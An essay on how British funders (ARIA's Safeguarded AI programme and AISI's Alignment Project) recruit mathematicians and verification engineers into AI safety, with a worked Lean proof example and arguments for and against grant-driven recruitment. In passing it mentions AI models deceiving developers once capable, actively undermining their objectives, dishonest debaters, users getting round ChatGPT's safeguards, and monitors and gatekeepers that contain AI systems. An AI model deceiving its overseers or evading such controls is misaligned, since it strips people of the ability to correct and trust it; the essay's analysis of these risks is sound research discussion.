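# Recruiting mathematicians and formal-methods researchers into AI safety through targeted funding

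## Who is being recruited, and for what

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2024, British public funders have been paying people from outside the field to join it, including mathematicians who work on category theory and computer scientists who prove programs correct. The two main schemes are Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Alignment Project, a grant fund of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Both will succeed only if grants can attract specialists to a new problem and the specialists' skills are useful there.

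### Three occupations

A category theorist studies structure in the abstract. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and an arrow from A to B combines with an arrow from B to C to give an arrow from A to C. (Combining arrows has to be associative, and every object needs an arrow to itself that changes nothing.) This definition requires so little that it fits electrical circuits and computer programs as well as sets and functions. Mathematicians originally developed the subject to carry ideas between branches of mathematics, such as from topology to algebra, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Applied category theory featured in Quanta Magazine*. The daily work consists of definitions, diagrams and proofs. A typical task is to define what it means to connect two systems, then prove that the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts.

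Applied category theorists use category theory to describe real systems. In *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, Wolchover (2026) reports that the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote in 2011 of an urge to study "something slightly more earthy". More than 100 mathematicians have since taken a similar turn. Researchers in the field disagree about how applied the results are. In an online exchange, *Category Theory* (Comfort and Baez, 2024), Cole Comfort thought that most of the research would produce nothing of concrete value for a very long time, while Baez pointed to AI systems, quantum technology and software for modelling epidemics. Baez allowed that some pure category theorists might call themselves applied because it sounds fashionable.

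Proof-assistant developers build software, such as Lean, in which a person writes a proof so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking. The developers also build libraries of proved mathematics and tools that fill in routine steps. Bugs in these tools do little harm because the kernel rejects a bad proof wherever it came from.

Verification engineers write down exactly what a real piece of software or hardware must do, then prove that it does it. Their best-known successes include seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the ARIA programme that Ammann directs, cites a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that put verified components such as seL4 into real machines, including a manned helicopter. They held up under sustained attack by testers. Ammann adds that the effort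 of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

Here is a very small example of such work in Lean. A pump receives a request for an amount of a drug and must never deliver more than a set limit.

```lean
def dose (limit request : Nat) : Nat :=
  if request ≤ limit then request else limit

theorem dose_le_limit (limit request : Nat) :
    dose limit request ≤ limit := by
  unfold dose
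  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.le_refl limit
```

The first two lines are the program. The theorem statement is the specification, which says that the dose does not exceed the limit, for any limit and any request. The rest is the proof, which has two cases. If the request is within the limit, so is the dose. Otherwise, the program delivers exactly the limit. The proof covers every whole number, while testing even a million requests would leave others unchecked.

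But the specification requires very little. A pump that never delivers anything satisfies it, and so does one whose limit is set at a lethal amount. Much of a verification engineer's skill is in noticing such gaps.

### Alignment, and why most of it is experimental

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, act as their developers and users intend. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into stopping an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it attempts them, and designing systems that do not attempt them.

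Somebody wrote the pump program line by line, but developers train a large language model. The result is billions of numbers, and no one can tell from them what the model will do. There is no specification of "acts as intended" to prove anything against, and no code that an engineer could reason through case by case. But the model is easy to run, so alignment researchers mostly train it in different ways, test how it behaves and probe its internal activity.

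*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, describes two of the standard tests. In an evaluation, the tester puts a finite set of questions to a model and estimates how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. Both can reveal problems, but neither gives much confidence that none remain, because users can prompt a model in ways that no tester tried. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, usually known as "davidad", also wrote that "very little R&D effort" was going into quantitative guarantees, even by the standards of AI safety, since most people thought them impossible or impractical. He was making the case for his own programme, but the release of ChatGPT also showed the weakness of testing. OpenAI had evaluated the model over several months, and users found ways round its safety measures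 within a day.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

That last example comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper sets out the approach that ARIA's programme started from. A guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components.

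The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI system acts. Without one, an engineer can prove things only about the system's outputs, as with the pump. Proving something about the patient also requires a model of how the level of the drug in the blood responds to each dose. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 means no model, level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally verified against the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A good world model also has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where one can put probabilities on the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where one cannot.

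The specification states which effects are acceptable. For the pump, it might be that the drug stays below a toxic concentration for the next 24 hours, except with a probability of one in a million. Engineers routinely write specifications like this for aircraft controllers and robots. "Never give harmful advice" is far harder to specify precisely, because harm has no clear boundary and depends on facts about the person advised. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the measure.

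The verifier then shows that the AI system meets the specification within the world model. The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Only the top three grades count as strong, and ordinary testing ranks near the bottom. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, ideally with a proof certificate, which can be checked quickly even if it was very hard to find. The program that checks a formal proof can be a few hundred lines long, so people need to trust only those lines and can leave the search for the proof to an AI they do not trust.

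Put together, the guarantee looks like this. Let 𝓜 be the set of world models that the experts cannot rule out, and ε the level of risk that society has decided to accept. The verifier has to establish that

P(harm in M) ≤ ε, for every model M in 𝓜,

when the AI system in question is in control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's first call for proposals, defines correctness in the same way. The AI system itself may remain a black box. If later observations stop fitting the world model, a monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system.

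Even a flawless proof gives little assurance over a long period unless the world model, 𝓜, is extremely accurate. Suppose a proof shows that a controller meets its specification over n steps in the model, and that the model goes wrong with a probability of at most δ at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the controller should then meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over a thousand steps and 37% over ten thousand.

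The world may be too complicated for this approach, but the paper argues that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. That seems right, though people can inspect an assumption and still get it wrong. The paper concedes that it may be impossible to model human behaviour both readably and accurately. It suggests listing a set of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is cautious, but the larger the set, the harder it is to prove any useful system safe.

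### Why the plan called for outsiders

Dalrymple wanted a single language that would take in differential equations, Markov processes (in which a system jumps at random between states) and a dozen other modelling formalisms, and he named category theory as the method for designing it. Some guarantees depend on joining models written in different formalisms. For example, a lockdown changes when people use power, so anyone who wants a guarantee about the electricity grid during an epidemic has to join a model of the grid to a model of the epidemic. One team may have used differential equations and the other a Markov process. ARIA told applicants that modelling communities unfamiliar with each other's abstractions were "part of the problem to be solved".

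The need also appears in small technical matters. An engineer who replaces a detailed model of a motor with a simpler one can rely on the result only if the simpler model allows for everything the detailed one can do. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a "sound abstraction" or, in the language of category theory, an "oplax coalgebra morphism".

The other two groups bring more familiar tools. Proof-assistant developers know how to check proofs from untrusted sources with a small, trusted checker, and verification engineers know how specifications fail. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that obtaining strong guarantees, even for fairly simple properties of software, was a heavy burden that required "highly specialised cognitive labour". Someone who has spent five years running experiments on language models has had little reason to learn any of this. It is fairly safe to infer that few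 alignment researchers had these skills, though the inference rests on the work the field was doing, not on a head count.

### The two funders

ARIA is a public agency that funds research it thinks would not otherwise happen. It calls the people it funds Creators. Its Safeguarded AI programme has run since mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI act only within proved limits. The often-quoted £59 million is the budget of the whole programme. At the launch, C2D3, a data-science centre at the University of Cambridge, described that money as spread over three technical areas and three to five years. The theory part, TA1.1, through which most of the category theorists joined, had up to £3.5 million for the first year and an estimated £1.9 million for a second phase, or about 9% of the total. A later call for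 software and user interfaces offered £14.2 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and ARIA had set aside another £18 million for machine learning before it changed its plans in 2025.

AISI is the government body that tests the most powerful AI models before their release. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities that includes ARIA. The fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, when AISI announced the first 60 projects in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. AISI is funding many lines of research rather than building a single toolkit. Formal guarantees are just one of them, though two of AISI's advisers on the project, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln,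 argue for them strongly. AISI sorts its open questions by discipline so that an economist or a complexity theorist can go straight to the familiar ones, and it says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". The government promised a second round for summer 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* has since listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, but says other academic grants may be available.

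### Four questions

Four things determine whether targeted funding brings specialists into alignment, and a scheme can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Do people come? A grant recruits someone only if that person would otherwise have worked on something else.
2. Is their work alignment work? A mathematician can describe existing research in a funder's terms and carry on as before. This is relabelling, and it is hard to spot from outside. Honest work on a funder's problem may also turn out to have little bearing on how advanced AI behaves.
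3. Is it still needed? The argument of 2024 leaned on the scarcity of people who could write specifications and proofs. By May 2026 Ammann was planning for "fleets of AI agents" to produce the verified work, with people steering and auditing them.
4. Do they stay? Safeguarded AI still has a year to run, so nobody can yet know what its Creators will do once the money stops. Earlier programmes that recruited from neighbouring fields have already ended, and they offer some evidence.

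## The case that a well-posed, well-paid problem draws specialists in

The people who fund this work think specialists stayed away because nobody had shown them the problem in a form they could work on. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, made this argument in an October 2025 keynote at a conference AISI co-organised to bring outside experts into alignment. Edmund Lau wrote up the keynote as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving said alignment can frustrate researchers from mature disciplines because its core concepts are fuzzy and it is often unclear how a result would help. Scientists are "motivated by well-posed problems", he argued, so the field should write its problems in the language of each discipline and state what each formal version captures and misses.

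Irving's case does not depend on many of the recruits succeeding. By his estimate, people have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches. In theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes made a hopeless problem easy. Public-key cryptography, for example, grew from the realisation that some operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. A field that people have approached from few angles may have more such ideas left to find. Irving granted that every one of AISI's bets might fail, but he thought that evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would also be valuable, because governments could act on it. That is reasonable, though it makes the spending hard to fault, since either result would count as useful. The main risk is that a project gives no evidence either way.

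Dalrymple made a more specific version of this argument in ARIA's 2024 plan, which matched each part of Safeguarded AI to a claim that discouraged people from trying. The theorists and toolmakers were to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Other teams would challenge the claims that provably safe systems could not compete economically and that nobody would use them. Belief in such claims keeps mathematicians from applying for grants on the subject and reviewers from awarding them, but an agency with ARIA's remit can fund the work anyway.

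Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple, argued in a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, that this research should be part of a portfolio with other safety work, to prepare for different deadlines. Society will have to rely on existing tests if the danger comes within a year, but if it comes in three to five years, stronger guarantees could be ready, though only if somebody has started on them.

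### Turning gaps into problems

In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's Alignment Team explained how it produces well-posed problems. The team sketches a safety case for a proposed alignment method, which is a structured argument that a system trained this way would be safe. It then looks for the steps that nobody can yet justify. The team expects many of these gaps to be well-defined problems in existing fields, and it wants to find and pay experts from outside alignment to fill them.

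The main example is debate, a way of training AI systems through a game that honest answers are supposed to win. A dishonest player can sometimes construct an argument in polynomial time that an honest player would need exponential time to refute. For an argument with n parts, for example, the dishonest player might need n² steps and the honest player 2ⁿ. With 50 parts, that is 2,500 steps against about a million billion. Complexity theorists specialize in gaps like this. They could look for rules that close this one, and they wouldn't need to train a model or hold any opinion about the risks of AI to do so.

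Other gaps are harder to state. The people who judge debates may be systematically wrong, and a commenter on the agenda objected that a detailed enough account of human error would become as big as the whole alignment problem. The team replied that it would assume only that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. Theorists could then start looking for a version of debate that detects when flipping those answers would change the result and returns "uncertain" in those cases. The team acknowledged that this is still a big assumption about people. A theorem proved from it will be only as relevant as the assumption is realistic.

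The team thought existing problems alone could support ten times as many alignment theorists. Most of these problems are modular, so a newcomer can understand one without following the rest of the safety case. But the team admitted that many of the open problems it listed were not yet concrete enough to work on. Someone who knows both alignment and the outside discipline has to make them concrete first, and such people are scarce.

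### The April 2024 call as a recruiting instrument

ARIA had tried a similar approach a year earlier. Its call for TA1.1, which opened on 11 April 2024, listed eleven themes ARIA would welcome. One was string diagrams, which show processes as boxes joined by wires and come with rules for redrawing a picture without changing its meaning. Another was fibrations, which arrange a family of structures over another structure, such as the possible states of a machine over the modes it can run in. Most AI researchers would not know these terms, but an applied category theorist would recognize them as colleagues' research topics. ARIA added that it meant to encourage people in these areas without discouraging anyone else. Its funded projects include one on string diagrams for probabilistic processes, led by Fabio Zanasi at University College London.

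Applicants did not have to understand the whole plan or know all the concepts in the call. Each project had to be "plausibly critical", meaning that the best route to ARIA's modelling language might well require solving that particular problem. ARIA encouraged a narrow scope in its answers to applicants' questions, and explained that this part of the programme required no new work on machine learning. It did want success criteria precise enough to write in Lean, meaning the theorems that would be the main result of a paper if all went well. So a mathematician could submit something close to an ordinary research plan, and ARIA would count it as a success if they proved, say, three properties of a construction.

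Another obstacle is that senior academics have little time left after teaching and administration, and junior ones often cannot lead a grant. ARIA was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time and to support early-career researchers as project leads. It encouraged team members to give the project most of their working hours, set no upper limit on a single budget, and let individuals apply without an institution. Paying for most of a researcher's week also makes it harder for them to change fields in name only, because a mathematician funded for one day a week can spend the other four on their old research.

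ARIA also invited people who make mathematics videos, interactive tutorials and expository blog posts. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, shows why he might have wanted them. At the time, he planned to handle Knightian uncertainty with infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop. Kolly and Segerie reported her claim that only three people in the world fully understood the original series of articles on it, and called this a significant obstacle to a large international project. Tutorials would do little to attract category theorists, but the engineers and scientists who were supposed to use the finished language would need them.

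Once funded, Creators were to meet every quarter and spend much of the time working out how to make their abstractions compatible. In August 2025, 50 category theorists and software engineers gathered in Bristol (Baez, 2025, *Safeguarded AI Meeting*). Meetings like this can give a newcomer colleagues in the new subject, which money alone cannot do.

ARIA planned to survey the Creators confidentially twice a year, asking whose results others were using, who was using other people's, how collaborative each Creator was, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about the work. It would use the answers to approximate each Creator's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what one member contributes to a group. The value is the average of what a member adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join. If a theorist's definition is worth 0 alone,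 a programmer's tool is worth 2 alone, and the two together are worth 6, the theorist adds 0 by joining first and 4 by joining second, so the theorist's value is 2. The programmer's is 4, the average of 2 and 6. The theorist gets credit for a definition that is useless until somebody builds on it, a kind of contribution that university departments rarely reward. However, a survey of a few dozen colleagues can also measure popularity.

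All work had to be open, with papers under a Creative Commons licence, software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, and a pledge of non-aggression over any patents. This lets academics publish as usual and lets outsiders build on the results. In a later call, ARIA gave a further reason for openness. The tools might one day help several parties check that AI systems comply with international agreements, and those parties would first have to trust the tools.

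The exploratory projects were then supposed to converge. ARIA wanted a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages, with a lead author it would choose from the first Creators. In mid-2026, after he had left ARIA, Dalrymple was expecting a document of several hundred pages that September, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. ARIA also wrote in 2024 of "nucleating a research community beyond the programme", hoping that a small group with shared tools would keep attracting members without ARIA's money. In May 2026, ARIA said it was still trying to work out how to maintain the tools and secure a supply of contributors.

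### The safeguard against relabelling

Generous terms also attract people who want to be paid to continue their existing work. ARIA's main protection was to make applicants explain how their problem differed from the normal course of their research "were it not for ARIA". The proposal guidelines, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme TA1.1 Call* (2024), worded this as what applicants would focus on instead if they were not selected. Applicants also had to state how much of each person's time the project would take and whether they had, or were seeking, other funding for similar work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.4 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) show that the agency kept the safeguard when it turned to social scientists that October.

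An assessor can check some of this. Publications show what an applicant has been working on, and a false statement about other grants is risky because the other funders have records. But nobody can check what an applicant would have done next, and every applicant could guess which answer would help. Proposals were limited to four pages, which left little room for a detailed account.

ARIA's other selection criteria made relabelling harder to detect. It looked for deep knowledge of the problem and advanced skills in the proposed area, and it regarded preliminary results as a good sign. These criteria favour projects close to the applicant's existing work, while the safeguard favours projects further from it. The easiest way for applicants to satisfy both is to take a modest step from their current work and describe it as a new direction. Sometimes a modest step is what the programme needs,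 but in an application it looks much the same as relabelling.

ARIA also assessed applicants' "intrinsic motivation" to work on the project and asked why no other person or team would be more effective. Assessing motivation is sensible if the work is to continue after the grant ends, since people who enjoy a problem tend to return to it. But a mathematician can be fascinated by fibrations and have no interest in whether AI is safe, and may well keep working on fibrations when the money stops.

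Even an answer that ARIA could not verify had some use, because it came with commitments. Applicants had to say what they would achieve after three, six and twelve months, and a Creator who wanted to change problems had to discuss it with the programme director. ARIA could therefore check whether Creators proved the theorems they had promised, whatever they would have done without the grant. A better test of the grants' effect would be to follow the applicants ARIA narrowly rejected. If they did similar work with other money, the programme probably redirected few people.

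### One year of money

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards from the £3.5 million, or roughly £220,000 to £350,000 each. Applicants had just under seven weeks to write a proposal. They were to hear by 10 July 2024 and sign contracts within eight weeks. The funding would run to September 2025. ARIA planned to decide in March 2025, about six months into the work, whether to pay for another year. The second phase had little more than half the first's budget, and existing Creators would have to apply again alongside newcomers.

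A year is too short to change fields. A team that needed a postdoctoral researcher would spend part of the year hiring one, and would be thinking about its next application before it had many results. A professor with a permanent job can treat the year as a sabbatical and then return to their old work, but someone on a temporary contract needs papers that their next employer, probably a mathematics or computer science department, will value. The safest project for a junior researcher is therefore one that counts as good category theory whether or not it helps with AI.

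But ARIA was mostly asking people to change problems, which is easier than changing fields. A Creator in TA1.1 could remain a category theorist and never train a neural network. ARIA also had a reason to keep its first commitment short. It began with the theory because most of the programme depended on whether the theory made progress, and a dozen or so small projects were an inexpensive way to find out. A year seems enough for that. The drawback is that people who never left their field can easily return to their old problems.

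ARIA offered better terms for the software. In its February 2025 call, it planned to divide £14.2 million among three to six teams, or between £2.4 million and £4.7 million each, for 27 to 30 months. Teams still faced a review after 12 months, but those that passed would continue without another competition. Some teams could recruit staff after starting. ARIA was also more explicit about relevance, ruling out projects that were "merely thematically or topically related" to its plan. On similar terms, a theorist could have spent several months learning something new. By contrast, the security-software call that ARIA had open in November 2026 is for work in eight-week sprints by teams that already combine security, verification and AI skills.

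### The Alignment Project's open invitation

ARIA's call suited people with specialist mathematical knowledge, such as what a fibration is. UK AISI sought a wider range of applicants. When it opened the Alignment Project, it welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the subject and said that progress would need experts who "may have never considered this topic before". In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI encouraged anyone unsure whether their research was in scope to apply and let AISI decide.

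In August 2025, Irving sought recruits by posting an invitation, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, on the public chat forum for users of Lean. Irving (2025) explained that verification engineers could help by hardening the infrastructure and tools on which AI safety depends, or by formalising mathematical results about safety. Many of them already harden software, so the first option requires a smaller change of direction, but it also teaches them less about alignment.

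AISI's most distinctive offer was help from someone who knows the field. After submitting a short expression of interest, each shortlisted applicant would spend four weeks developing the full proposal with a "Research Sponsor". AISI also offers projects an experienced alignment researcher to "bounce ideas off" throughout, along with computing power for experiments. An alignment researcher can tell a mathematician in the first week that a proposed theorem assumes away the hard part of the problem. ARIA's Creators had a programme director and one another, but many of their colleagues were also new to AI safety.

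A month of conversation should also reveal relabelling better than four pages of prose. But AISI helps applicants improve the proposals that it will then judge, and a sponsor who has spent weeks on a proposal may want it to succeed. Helping newcomers also takes AISI's alignment researchers away from their own research.

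## The case that money cannot buy alignment insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects grants to brilliant outsiders to produce little useful research. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked on alignment long before governments took an interest. In 2022 he wrote MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why he thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. He argued in point 40 that funders will not get great alignment work by hiring "legible geniuses" who made their names elsewhere, even at $5 million each. A legible genius is someone whose talent is clear from results others can check, such as a mathematician with a famous theorem.

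The work Yudkowsky has in mind is coming up with new ideas, and he gives an example from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that carry training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually switched to ReLU, or max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU works much better, and anyone can understand it once somebody has pointed it out. Yudkowsky thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of ideas that simple, would let people build a safe superintelligence in about six months. A funder today can't commission such an idea because nobody can describe it in advance.

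He gives several reasons why hiring famous people won't help. People who excelled in fields with quick, clear feedback may do worse without it. They also chose fields where their talent would show, even if the world needed them elsewhere. As newcomers, they probably don't know where the real difficulties lie and can't tell good alignment work from bad. Funders can't tell either, he wrote, unless he closely supervises them, and he lacks the stamina for that.

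Yudkowsky objects to paying people in advance because somebody predicts that they will do well. He has a little more hope for large prizes awarded to people who have already done good work. He has nothing against mathematicians. In the worlds he thinks would survive, half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. He also concedes that very talented people have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, interested in the problem and well read in it.

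### Would Terence Tao come?

For years, people who wanted the field to spend more on talent cited Terence Tao, the Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, as their example. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced a public question session to follow a series of published conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers. At that session, in March 2022, someone asked Yudkowsky what he thought about "unironically hiring Terry Tao".

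Yudkowsky replied that MIRI would "absolutely pay" Tao "if he showed up" wanting to work on the problem. But he said that every time he had asked about trying something like this, all the advisers told him that you cannot pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that "we" had already verified extensively that it doesn't particularly work for university professors. He didn't say who the professors were or what anyone had offered them.

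The questioner was unconvinced and wanted someone to test the idea on Tao himself, noting that John von Neumann sometimes did contract work for extraordinary sums. Another participant couldn't tell whether Tao had turned MIRI down or MIRI had just assumed that he would. Tao might never have heard of MIRI, but Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said on the company's podcast that month that he had talked to Tao about the problem. Hassabis imagined the world's best scientists assembling to analyse AI systems, and perhaps prove things about them, once the systems were close to being dangerous.

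Other evidence about large offers is thin. In a forum debate at about that time, one participant said that people had offered leading academics, mostly in machine learning and computer science, salaries above $500,000 a year. There were few such offers, and the academics often refused them. The participant added that some people react badly and might see the money as a kind of bribe. But MIRI was also hard to join. Its recommended path included attending one of its workshops, going to meetings of a local group and publishing ideas on its forum before applying. A critic worked out that the nearest group to Tao's office was a six-hour drive away. A former MIRI recruiter blamed the half-hearted hiring mainly on a shortage of managers. MIRI's failure to attract famous mathematicians is therefore weak evidence about what money can do.

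The advisers' claim also conflicts less with ARIA's and AISI's plans than it seems to. If the best people work only on what interests them, a funder can look for the part of alignment that already interests them, as ARIA did when it asked for work on string diagrams and fibrations. One forum user, who had always used "Tao" to mean any brilliant mathematician, gave up on recruiting stars. They came to prefer hiring many PhD students and promising most of them research posts afterwards, with tenure for most of those. This plan would at least reach people at the age Yudkowsky favours.

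### Talent without quick feedback

In most of science, people learn from failed attempts. Yudkowsky worries about feedback in alignment because he thinks the attempt that matters is the first one with a system capable of overpowering humanity, and that nobody will survive to learn from a failure. He also expects many problems to stay hidden in weaker systems. For instance, a model might start deceiving its developers only when it is capable enough to benefit. A newcomer could then spend years getting good results on weak systems and learn little about strong ones.

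Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, accepted part of Yudkowsky's argument in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He also agreed that the field will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of its biggest questions. But he thought Yudkowsky had confused having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Researchers can study deception in advance, build toy models of other failures, and measure how far they are from understanding a model's internals. UK AISI reports that small-scale experiments already show signs that advanced AI could actively undermine its intended objectives, which supports Christiano on this point.

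People in the field still disagree about how much such experiments can teach. One commenter on a later forum post, *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, argued that good research asks narrow questions, such as whether people can detect a language model going wrong by monitoring its written reasoning. Another comment set out the opposing assumption, that what works for current systems reveals little about superintelligent ones. Anyone who holds the first view can give a newcomer quick feedback, whereas the second view implies that even the field's veterans get none.

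Mathematicians don't fit neatly into Yudkowsky's picture, because they are used to waiting to find out whether their work matters. A proof assistant can check a finished proof in seconds, but it may take decades to find out whether a definition was worth making, and category theorists spend much of their time on definitions. Yudkowsky named no one who had made the move and failed. Neither he nor Christiano cited any research on how scientists' work holds up after a change of field, which would be a better test than either man's intuitions.

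### Finding the real difficulties

Yudkowsky says he worked out the dangers of AI without anyone prompting him, and he finds it hard to be hopeful about anyone who waited for a persuasive argument. He writes that reading his list of these dangers cannot make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write the list from scratch. This standard would exclude nearly everyone a funding call is meant to reach.

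A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment called this view "insane" in the comments on Christiano's reply. The student couldn't think of any other field like it, and pointed out that nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change themselves before they help to mitigate it. The student had also written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky but hadn't published it, partly for fear of looking like "a self-impressed newcomer". Yudkowsky's standard may therefore put off some mathematicians who are already moving into alignment.

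Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, also challenged Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody else could have written the list by naming five more difficulties "off the top of my head". One rests on Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, which shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Hubinger concluded that no general method of inspecting models can reliably pick out those that behave in a desired way, though researchers might still check for an internal mechanism that guarantees the behaviour. Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn the points into a post but thought his own were more central. A theoretical computer scientist would know Rice's theorem well and might have reached the same conclusion within a day of hearing the question.

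Newcomers can now start from published lists of open problems. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) describes thirteen difficulties in a few pages. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matches his list to current research. It counts 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction or shutdown. A mathematician can read that in an afternoon and see where few people are working. However, the review calls the problems "noncanonical" and attributes them to one view of the field, so a newcomer who trusts the list is also adopting that view.

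People can know the list and still not work on what is on it. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, because people tend to choose whatever is most tractable and aren't picky about what it helps with. He was describing people already in the field, but mathematicians looking for a theorem to prove will also be drawn to the most tractable problems.

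### Recognising good work

To explain why MIRI had money but not enough useful research, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that the scarce resource was experts' attention. A funder that can measure what it wants can pay people to improve that number and give them little further thought. Otherwise, somebody has to read each paper, check it and listen to the argument for why it matters, and that work doubles when the grants double.

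Daniel Kirmani, another participant in that discussion, proposed reviewing a random sample of the work and paying according to its quality. If a funder received 100 papers and had time to review five, it could pay twenty times the normal reward for each good paper in the sample. Each author's expected payment would be the same as if reviewers had read every paper, and reviewers would have 95% less to read. But they would still have to recognise good papers, and Yudkowsky doubts that they can.

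His own preference for prizes has the same weakness. Judging a result later is easier than predicting who will produce it. After he published his list, some readers offered to build markets in which investors would fund researchers in return for a share of any later prize, so that investors would bear the cost of backing the wrong person. But if an alignment idea gets only one decisive test, and failure is fatal, the best evidence about who deserves the prize will arrive too late.

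Christiano is more hopeful about judging research. He wrote that checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He meant people checking proposals from AI systems, but if he is right, a funder should also be able to recognise a good idea it could never have had. This is hard to reconcile with his view that many alignment projects miss the point, since somebody judged those projects worth doing. Checking is clearly easier than generation for a proof or a piece of software, but it may not be for a claim about which concepts will matter when AI systems are far more capable than people.

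Because of the same doubt, at least one forum critic opposes government money in particular and claims that a community of hobbyists would do better. Another user replied that the danger is smaller where feedback is decent, as in experiments on models, and that machine learning makes good progress with a lot of public funding.

### Buying solutions to a defined problem

Yudkowsky's reasons apply best to someone hired to work out, for example, what it would mean for a system far cleverer than its users to act as they intend. That person may work for years without knowing whether the question is the right one, and the funder won't know either. But a funder can also define a problem and pay for the solution. A complexity theorist whom AISI asks to close the gap between honest and dishonest players in debate learns something from each failed proof. AISI has already decided where the difficulty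 lies, and other complexity theorists or a proof assistant can check the result, so neither the theorist nor the people checking the work need unusual insight into alignment.

*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, another forum post, treats the two kinds of work as successive stages. Its author doubts that even 40 highly motivated and well-funded top AI scientists could solve alignment in a few years. Part of the first stage is narrowing down how the danger arises, so that top scientists are easier to convince and the eventual team agrees on the problem. The original Manhattan Project had that advantage. As one participant in the debate over MIRI's hiring pointed out, physicists had already worked out most of the theory, and Los Alamos faced a fairly concrete engineering problem.

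This approach requires the funder to choose the right problem first, which takes the insight that Yudkowsky thinks money can't buy. Christiano observed that researchers in other fields pick problems because they look well posed and just within reach. People chose to work on alignment because it is important, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved. A funder that looks for well-posed pieces of alignment is again favoring tractable problems, and the pieces it finds may not be the ones that matter.

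Dalrymple's 2023 list shows how much depends on the choice. He proposed specifying the absence of a catastrophe, which is easier than specifying human values. When a commenter doubted that anyone could verify such a large model of the world, Dalrymple answered that the calculated bounds on risk could always be sound, though perhaps too loose to be useful. In that case the system would stay contained, and the result would be "a flop rather than a foom". He thought the hard part was the modelling framework that ARIA later funded, and he said it would be wonderful if others came to see this as potentially the hard part of AI safety as a whole.

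Another commenter argued that such a framework might not help prevent a catastrophe in which AI systems are so persuasive that they drive people effectively insane. Writing a specification that rules this out would require knowing which arguments mislead people, the commenter said, and that might require a full account of human values or of good reasoning. Dalrymple replied that people would settle moral questions while drafting the specification, with help from AI no smarter than they are. He would also penalise plans that made the world diverge too far from its normal course. The commenter then asked how to define "diverge" so that an AI could still do useful things, which always have side effects, but couldn't spread propaganda. A category theorist could deliver everything Dalrymple wanted from the modelling framework without answering that question.

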